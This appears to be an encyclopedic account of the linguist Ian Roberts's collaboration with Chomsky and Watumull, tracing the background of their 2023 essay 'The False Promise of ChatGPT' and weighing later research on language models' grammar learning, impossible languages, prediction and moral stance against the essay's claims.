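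Gärtner (2023), in *Merge vs. "Lerge"*, found a property that differs. Brackets make no difference to ⊕, so (A ⊕ B) ⊕ C equals A ⊕ (B ⊕ C). If someone is arrogant, bold and cunning, it doesn't matter which two attributes one combines first. In syntax the grouping does matter:

- {Chomsky, {admires, Leibniz}}: Leibniz is the object, so Chomsky admires Leibniz.
- {Leibniz, {admires, Chomsky}}: Chomsky is the object, so Leibniz admires Chomsky.

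Watumull and Roberts (2023), in *Rebuttal to "Merge Is Not 'Lerge'"*, replied that Merge generates both structures and that the difference in meaning arises outside it. They also noted that Leibniz never stated the rule about brackets. Gärtner (2023), in *Eademne Sunt?*, answered that the rule makes the two groupings equal, which is more than saying that both exist. Gärtner's argument is stronger, since {X, {Y, Z}} and {{X, Y}, Z} are different sets whatever they mean. But Watumull and Roberts had already written that even a misreading of Leibniz would leave their analysis intact, because they were looking in the past for ideas of present value and did not claim to write conventional history.

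They published the rebuttal in August 2023, five months after the ChatGPT essay, and thanked Chomsky for discussing the subject with them. By then the three had been working together for at least five years.

### The grammar of extraterrestrials

On 26 May 2018, METI International, an organisation that wants to send messages to other planets, held a workshop in Los Angeles called "Language in the Cosmos". Watumull presented a paper he had written with Roberts and Chomsky. Smithsonian magazine's *How to Communicate with Aliens* names Roberts as the paper's first author. According to Mental Floss' *Linguists Say We Might Be Able to Communicate with Aliens*, the three thought it overwhelmingly likely that an extraterrestrial grammar would also rest on Merge.

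Chomsky once thought it highly likely that an alien language would violate UG, so that humans could study it only slowly, as they study physics. Universe Today's *Language in the Cosmos I* cites a 1983 interview in which he said this. He changed his mind as he simplified his theory of UG. A long list of peculiar rules would probably be an accident of human evolution, but evolution might repeatedly produce a single operation as simple as Merge.

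Universe Today uses eyes to explain the idea. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved their eyes separately, but these are strikingly alike because the laws of optics allow only one good design for an animal that needs sharp sight. The three authors think the laws of computation constrain language in the same way.

In *Rethinking universality*, Watumull and Chomsky (2020) later supported this with an experiment by the computer scientists Marvin Minsky and Daniel Bobrow, who ran thousands of the simplest possible Turing machines. Some stopped at once, erased their data or looped for ever, and all the others counted in effectively the same way. Watumull and Chomsky argued that counting reduces to a form of Merge, so a search through simple programs should soon find Merge too. But the experiment involved very small programs, which are weak evidence for how brains evolved.

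At the workshop, the philosopher Gonzalo Munévar objected that creatures with different senses and minds would not develop similar scientific theories, or even similar mathematics. If he is right, a shared Merge would help little, since the two sides might have no concepts in common to combine.

The planned book chapter was published. An early call for contributions on LINGUIST List, a website for professional linguists, included "Universal or Terrestrial Grammar?" under Roberts's name alone. Vakoch (2018) updated the call on 20 April in *Chapter Proposals for Xenolinguistics Book* and listed Chomsky and Watumull as co-authors. The change suggests that Roberts was invited first. The bookseller Schweitzer Online lists the finished chapter, "Universal Grammar", as number 15 in *Xenolinguistics*, by all three. Routledge published the book in 2023, according to the space journalist Leonard David.

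### Digital Democracies

Roberts's most direct contact with AI before the essay was a project on its social effects. From 2018 to 2021 he was principal investigator of "Giving Voice to Digital Democracies". The Humanities and Social Change International Foundation funded the project, with a grant of £750,000 according to his CV. CRASSH's *Giving Voice to Digital Democracies* opens with a user who asks Siri how to vote. Siri might recommend the party closest to the user's values or the one that offers its manufacturer the best tax breaks, and the user could not tell which. The team wanted to know how far developers can remove social bias from such systems, how to reduce the danger of false information, and what an applied ethics of the technology should look like.

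Roberts had treated language processing as outside his subject, but four years later, when CRASSH asked what excited him about the project, he mentioned the ethics of linguistic behaviour and how people convey social bias through syntax and word choice. He thought engineers needed a linguist's understanding of these problems to build better systems. He also said his experience of comparing languages was relevant because AI systems analyse and generate many of them.

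Roberts's team had more engineering expertise than he did. Bill Byrne, a professor of electrical engineering, and Ann Copestake, a professor of computational linguistics, were co-investigators. Tomalin, Roberts's former student, managed the project, and Stefanie Ullmann and Shauna Concannon were its postdoctoral researchers. Roberts's publication list of November 2021 contains no paper from the project, so there is little evidence of what he contributed to its research. The project's questions also did not lead directly to the essay, because the project studied how language technology affects society, while the 2023 essay is mainly about how the technology differs from a mind.

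### "Weak AI" and Oceanit

The essay's closest forerunner is "Rethinking universality", which Watumull and Chomsky wrote for the second of the three volumes in Roberts's honour. They use his parameter hierarchies to argue that language is economical, achieving the most with the least. They rewrite the word-order hierarchy as a Turing machine program that stops as soon as an answer determines the setting, so the child never has to compare whole grammars. Watumull and Chomsky call that method of comparison unintelligent and say many machine-learning systems use it. Roberts's own 1993 genetic-algorithm model is closer to that method than to the hierarchies.

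Watumull and Chomsky then turn to machine learning in general. They argue that a scientific theory has to be shorter than the data it explains, because otherwise it is only a list, and that researchers in nearly all AI laboratories have given up this standard and count a program as successful if it approximates the data. They call the results "weak AI" and predict that such systems "will never be genuinely intelligent". They contrast weak AI with "anthronoetic" AI, meaning programs that think as humans do. They say such programs, based on generative grammars, are "finally being built", and link in support to the AI page of Oceanit, the Honolulu technology company where Watumull worked.

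Oceanit's *Pushing the Edges of Wonderment* calls Roberts the company's Chief Philosophy Officer and head of AI, and credits him with leading the development of an "anthronoetic" system named NoME. He therefore had a professional interest in the view that the rest of the industry was on the wrong track. That doesn't make the view false, but the chapter does not test the alternative against the systems it dismisses. Roberts's 2021 CV lists no post at Oceanit.

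Several arguments from these years return in the essay, as Oceanit (2023) summarised it on the day of publication:

| The 2023 essay | Earlier version |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT matches patterns in huge amounts of data and gives the likeliest answer | Watumull and Chomsky describe machine learning as laborious training that links patterns to outputs |
| Description and prediction fall short of explanation | Watumull and Chomsky require a theory to compress its data, not just approximate them |
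| An intelligent mind must grasp what could not be the case | Watumull and Chomsky argue that a mind able to produce every explanation, true or false, would explain nothing |
| The human mind works with small amounts of information | Watumull and colleagues deny that children learn from masses of narrow examples |

It is not known who proposed or drafted the essay. Oceanit presented it as the joint opinion of Roberts, Chomsky and Watumull and did not describe how they divided the work. Most of the parallels are with a chapter that Roberts did not write, which suggests that the case against machine learning came mainly from Watumull and Chomsky. But this is weak evidence, because co-authors can share a view for years before all of them publish it.

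## What did the 2023 essay claim, and how have its claims fared?

The *New York Times* published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* on 8 March 2023, just over three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) called ChatGPT and its rivals "marvels of machine learning" and granted that they help with programming and with finding rhymes. But they feared that such programs would degrade science and ethics, because the programs predict without explaining and have a mistaken idea of language built into them. The same day, Fortune (2023) reported the essay as Chomsky's opinion and mentioned Roberts and Watumull as co-authors. Later critics also write mostly of Chomsky's claims, though all three men signed the essay containing the sentences that researchers have since tested.

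### Little data and an innate grammar

Chomsky and colleagues contrast ChatGPT, which takes in hundreds of terabytes of data, with a child, who builds a grammar "from minuscule data". They say the child can do this because of an innate, "genetically installed" system completely different from a machine learning program. That claim is stronger than Roberts's own ReCoS project needed, since it put little into UG and relied mostly on general principles of learning.

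Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley, argued the opposite in his 2023 paper "Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language". He wrote that models learn grammar even though their design is "relatively unconstrained", and concluded that learners don't need an innate grammar. He also expected that engineers would inevitably find ways to train models on much less text.

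Kodner, Payne and Heinz answered both points in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023). A child hears at most about ten million words a year, whereas GPT-3, a 2020 forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from 300 billion words and word fragments. A child would need 30,000 years to hear as much. Kodner and colleagues saw no reason to expect the gap to close, because engineers had for decades improved their programs by adding data.

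Their other argument comes from computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can learn from given data in a given time. A learner with limited data and time cannot be open to every language that a computer could describe, so it must favour some and ignore others. If a model ever learns English from only as much data as a child gets, its design must already favour the right grammars, and Kodner and colleagues ask what such a bias is if not a form of UG. It could be something else, because the mathematics requires only some restriction, and a general preference for simple patterns or for links between nearby words would also be one.

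Roni Katzir, a linguist at Tel Aviv University, replied to Piantadosi that language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition. In 2024 he and Danny Fox added that people who make an agreement error still know the rule, whereas a model has only its output, including the errors. Futrell and Mahowald (2025) reject this in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, arguing that researchers can separate what a model has stored from how well it puts that knowledge into words, and that linguists also infer people's knowledge from their behaviour.

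Futrell and Mahowald take a middle position. They think models do not replace linguistic theory but have learned far more grammar than generative linguists thought statistics could teach. In one experiment they cite, Ahuja and colleagues trained models on English-like text in which the subject always stood next to its verb. The text contained no sentences like "The key to the cabinets is on the table", but the models still preferred "is" to "are". A rule that the verb agrees with the nearest noun would have fitted the training text equally well, but it would have favoured "are".

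Their article drew 25 commentaries. Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz, a co-author of the reply to Piantadosi, called its centrism "an illusion". Johan Bolhuis and colleagues called models "useless for linguistics" because they calculate probabilities over strings of words, while the mind builds hierarchical structures. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald replied that a system can learn from strings and still represent structure, just as children learn from a stream of sound. They think the success of models is compatible with innate biases, though these need not be rigid or specific to language.

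Children learn language from far less data than models do, which is the best evidence for this part of the essay. It shows that children have some advantage over models. But children also hear speech from people they can see, about things they can touch, so the advantage may not be an innate grammar.

### Possible and impossible languages

Chomsky and colleagues' most testable claim was that UG limits the languages people can learn, while programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". They linked those words to a 2020 paper by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, who had found that an older type of neural network easily learned subject-verb agreement even when parts of the sentences were reversed.

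Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim on GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. They took about 100 million words of English, roughly what a child might hear, and altered them by rule to make three families of impossible languages:

- In the shuffled languages, the words and word fragments (tokens) of each sentence come in a new order. The order may be random, may depend on the length of the sentence, or may change only within short stretches.
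- In the reversed languages, all or part of each sentence runs backwards.
- In the counting languages, a marker shows whether the verb is singular or plural, but it comes four words or four tokens after the verb. "They clean his very messy bookshelf" has its plural marker after "bookshelf".

Each family had a control version close to normal English. Kallini and colleagues trained five models on each language and measured their perplexity on 10,000 new sentences. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is

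exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(token | preceding tokens)).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The models always did best on the control versions. They did much worse on the shuffled languages, but only slightly worse on the reversed and counting ones. In a closer test of the counting languages, the models predicted the marker best when it came directly after the verb.

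Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, read the same results as support for Chomsky. They argue that a random shuffle has no order to learn, and that a shuffle that depends on sentence length creates a different language for each length, which any learner would find hard. They give more weight to the finding that models learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English. This is a fair reading of the small gaps, though Futrell and Mahowald point out that every altered language was harder than English. Bowers and Mitchell also cite theorems showing that a learner good at one kind of data must be bad at another, which would contradict the essay's claim that programs like ChatGPT are "unlimited" in what they can learn.

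Tim Hunter raised a different problem in 2025. Kallini and colleagues did not compare rules that count words with rules that refer to phrases, which is the contrast linguists usually draw. Their control version puts the marker directly after the verb, which is also a rule about position in the string. The models may have done better with it only because the marker was closer to the verb.

Two teams have extended the experiment to other languages, with conflicting results. For *Anything Goes?* (2025), Yang, Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on translations of the same texts into 12 languages. In 11 of them, the models did better on the real language than on any shuffled or reversed version throughout training. In Italian, they did slightly better when every two tokens were swapped, but the difference was not significant. Comparisons across languages did not cleanly separate real languages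 from altered ones, since models did worse on real Russian, Turkish and Arabic than on one of the shuffled forms of English.

In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) compared nine languages with six altered versions of each. Models did better on the real language in 28 of 54 comparisons, where chance would give 27. In most cases the two learning curves were almost identical. When the first and third words were swapped, models did better on the altered version in seven of the nine languages. Ziv and colleagues used Wikipedia text, a simpler way of dividing it into tokens, and different training settings. They argue that a real preference for human languages should persist despite such changes, but their result may also depend on those choices.

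*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports the opposite result from a small experiment, in which GPT-2's final error was more than twice as high on reversed sentences as on natural ones (1.81 against 0.83). Each figure comes from a single training run, so they are weaker evidence than the averages in Kallini's study.

All these teams used GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with models of up to 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The table shows the percentage by which perplexity exceeded that of the matching control.

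| Change to English | GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 39% |
| Shuffle by sentence length | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Tokens in even positions first, then odd | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Verb marker four words late | 33% | 13% | 1% |

The gaps shrink from left to right, except for the random shuffle, which has no rule to find. Jia and colleagues conclude that large models rely more on meaning and less on word order, and that their results fit Chomsky's view better than Kallini's. However, Llama and Qwen had been trained on 9 and 18 trillion tokens of ordinary text before they were given any altered sentences. The essay compared language models with children learning a first language, but these models were more like fluent adults learning a code.

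The evidence about people is also limited. Futrell and Mahowald discuss a 2003 study in which Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught German speakers real and impossible rules of Italian and Japanese. The participants learned both kinds with equal accuracy, though only the real rules activated a part of the brain associated with language. Nobody can ethically raise a child on an impossible language, so the essay's claim about people rests mostly on the absence of such languages from the world.

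Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, consider strong claims on either side premature, because nobody has a measure of how impossible a language is. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, would rather learn from the models' failures to separate the two. For example, most models can recall every word of a long passage, and limiting that memory might make them favour the links between nearby words that are common in human languages.

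The claim of "equal facility" is therefore wrong for heavily scrambled languages but close to right for reversal and counting. The last two cases are more important for Chomsky, because linguists have long cited word-counting rules as something no human grammar uses.

### Stubborn John and the value of prediction

The essay's example of a likely error involves the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to". English speakers understand John as the object of the final "to", so the sentence means that he is so stubborn that other people can't usefully talk to him. In "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", however, John is the one who won't talk.

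Chomsky and colleagues suggested that a program might miss this by analogy with "John ate an apple" and "John ate". "John ate" still means that John ate something, so the program might take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John is too stubborn to talk to somebody or other. They said it could make this mistake because it "cannot explain the rules of English syntax". But hardly any English speakers can explain those rules either, and they still understand the sentence. The essay itself says that children build their grammar unconsciously.

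A correct answer from a current chatbot would prove little, because Chomsky discussed the same sentence in *Knowledge of Language* (1986), and his explanation may be in the chatbot's training data. A fairer test would use new sentences of the same kind, such as "The judge is too tired to argue with". Evidence on related constructions goes against the essay. Futrell and Mahowald review experiments in which models keep track of missing phrases, as in "Which book did you read?", where "which book" is the object of "read". Earlier statistical programs failed at this.

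They also tried a harder question on Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model. Murphy and colleagues, who argue that models miss basic principles of grammar, had invented the word "glart", which can mean an alien creature or the act of pleasing, and asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Claude gave the answer Murphy and colleagues intended, and added that the analysis would change if "glart" worked like Spanish *gustar*, whose subject is the thing liked. That point concerns who does what to whom, which is also the difficulty in the sentence about John. Futrell and Mahowald warn that single prompts are poor tests of grammar, and this one shows only that a model can reason well about one odd example.

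Chomsky and colleagues offer the sentence about John as an example of a broader forecast, that the predictions of machine learning systems "will always be superficial and dubious". An AI model's disproof of a mathematical conjecture that had been open for 80 years contradicts that forecast. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

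Chomsky and colleagues could reply that a correct result is still not an explanation. In their example, "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction, while an explanation adds that any such object would fall and that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. A proof meets part of this standard because it establishes what must be true and what cannot be. They treat the ability to say what could not be the case as the mark of intelligence.

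The rest of the standard fits mathematics badly. Nothing causes a theorem to be true, so if explanations need causes, human mathematicians don't explain anything in their proofs either. A better objection is that some proofs show why a result holds and others show only that it does. A disproof can be of the second kind, because one family of arrangements with too many pairs refutes the conjecture even if nobody understands why Erdős's limit fails. But that objection is to a particular proof, and it would apply equally if a person had written it.

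Kodner and colleagues defend a narrower point that the proof does not affect. They argue that a language model is not a scientific theory of language, because a theory has to give people an explanation they can interpret. A model can write a good explanation of something else, but its billions of parameters do not give people an explanation of English.

### Moral indifference

The last claim rests on a conversation in which Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to terraform Mars, that is, to make it habitable for people. ChatGPT gave arguments on both sides. When he asked for its own view, it replied that as an AI it had none. He then asked whether it was moral for people to consult "an amoral AI", and finally whether its "moral indifference" was itself immoral. ChatGPT answered that it had no moral beliefs and that its designers were responsible for aligning it with their principles.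 Chomsky and colleagues compared this to a "just following orders" defence and saw in it "something like the banality of evil".

The conversation is good evidence that ChatGPT avoided taking sides on terraforming in early 2023, but poor evidence of what such programs can do. Thoughtful people disagree about terraforming, so a balanced answer is not a sign of indifference, and Watumull did not ask about something like torture for comparison. He also supplied the words "amoral" and "indifference", and ChatGPT objected to the second, saying that a lack of moral beliefs does not necessarily make an AI indifferent. Chomsky and his colleagues write that programmers had "crudely restricted" ChatGPT on controversial subjects, so its evasions may reflect OpenAI's policy more than machine learning.

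Later models have been readier to give moral advice. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to rate advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from "The Ethicist", an advice column in the *New York Times*. The participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. This counts against the claim that such programs cannot take a moral position, but it does not refute the charge that they only summarise what others have written, because a skilful summary of existing advice could earn the same ratings.

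### What Roberts has said since

Roberts has taken little part in this dispute under his own name. He is not the first author of any of the 25 commentaries on Futrell and Mahowald's article, and his books since the essay are syntax textbooks. He has endorsed a collection on language models and linguistics from the academic publisher Vernon Press, which suggests he still follows the subject. We can't tell from the endorsement whether he would now change the essay's sentence about "equal facility" or its forecast about prediction.
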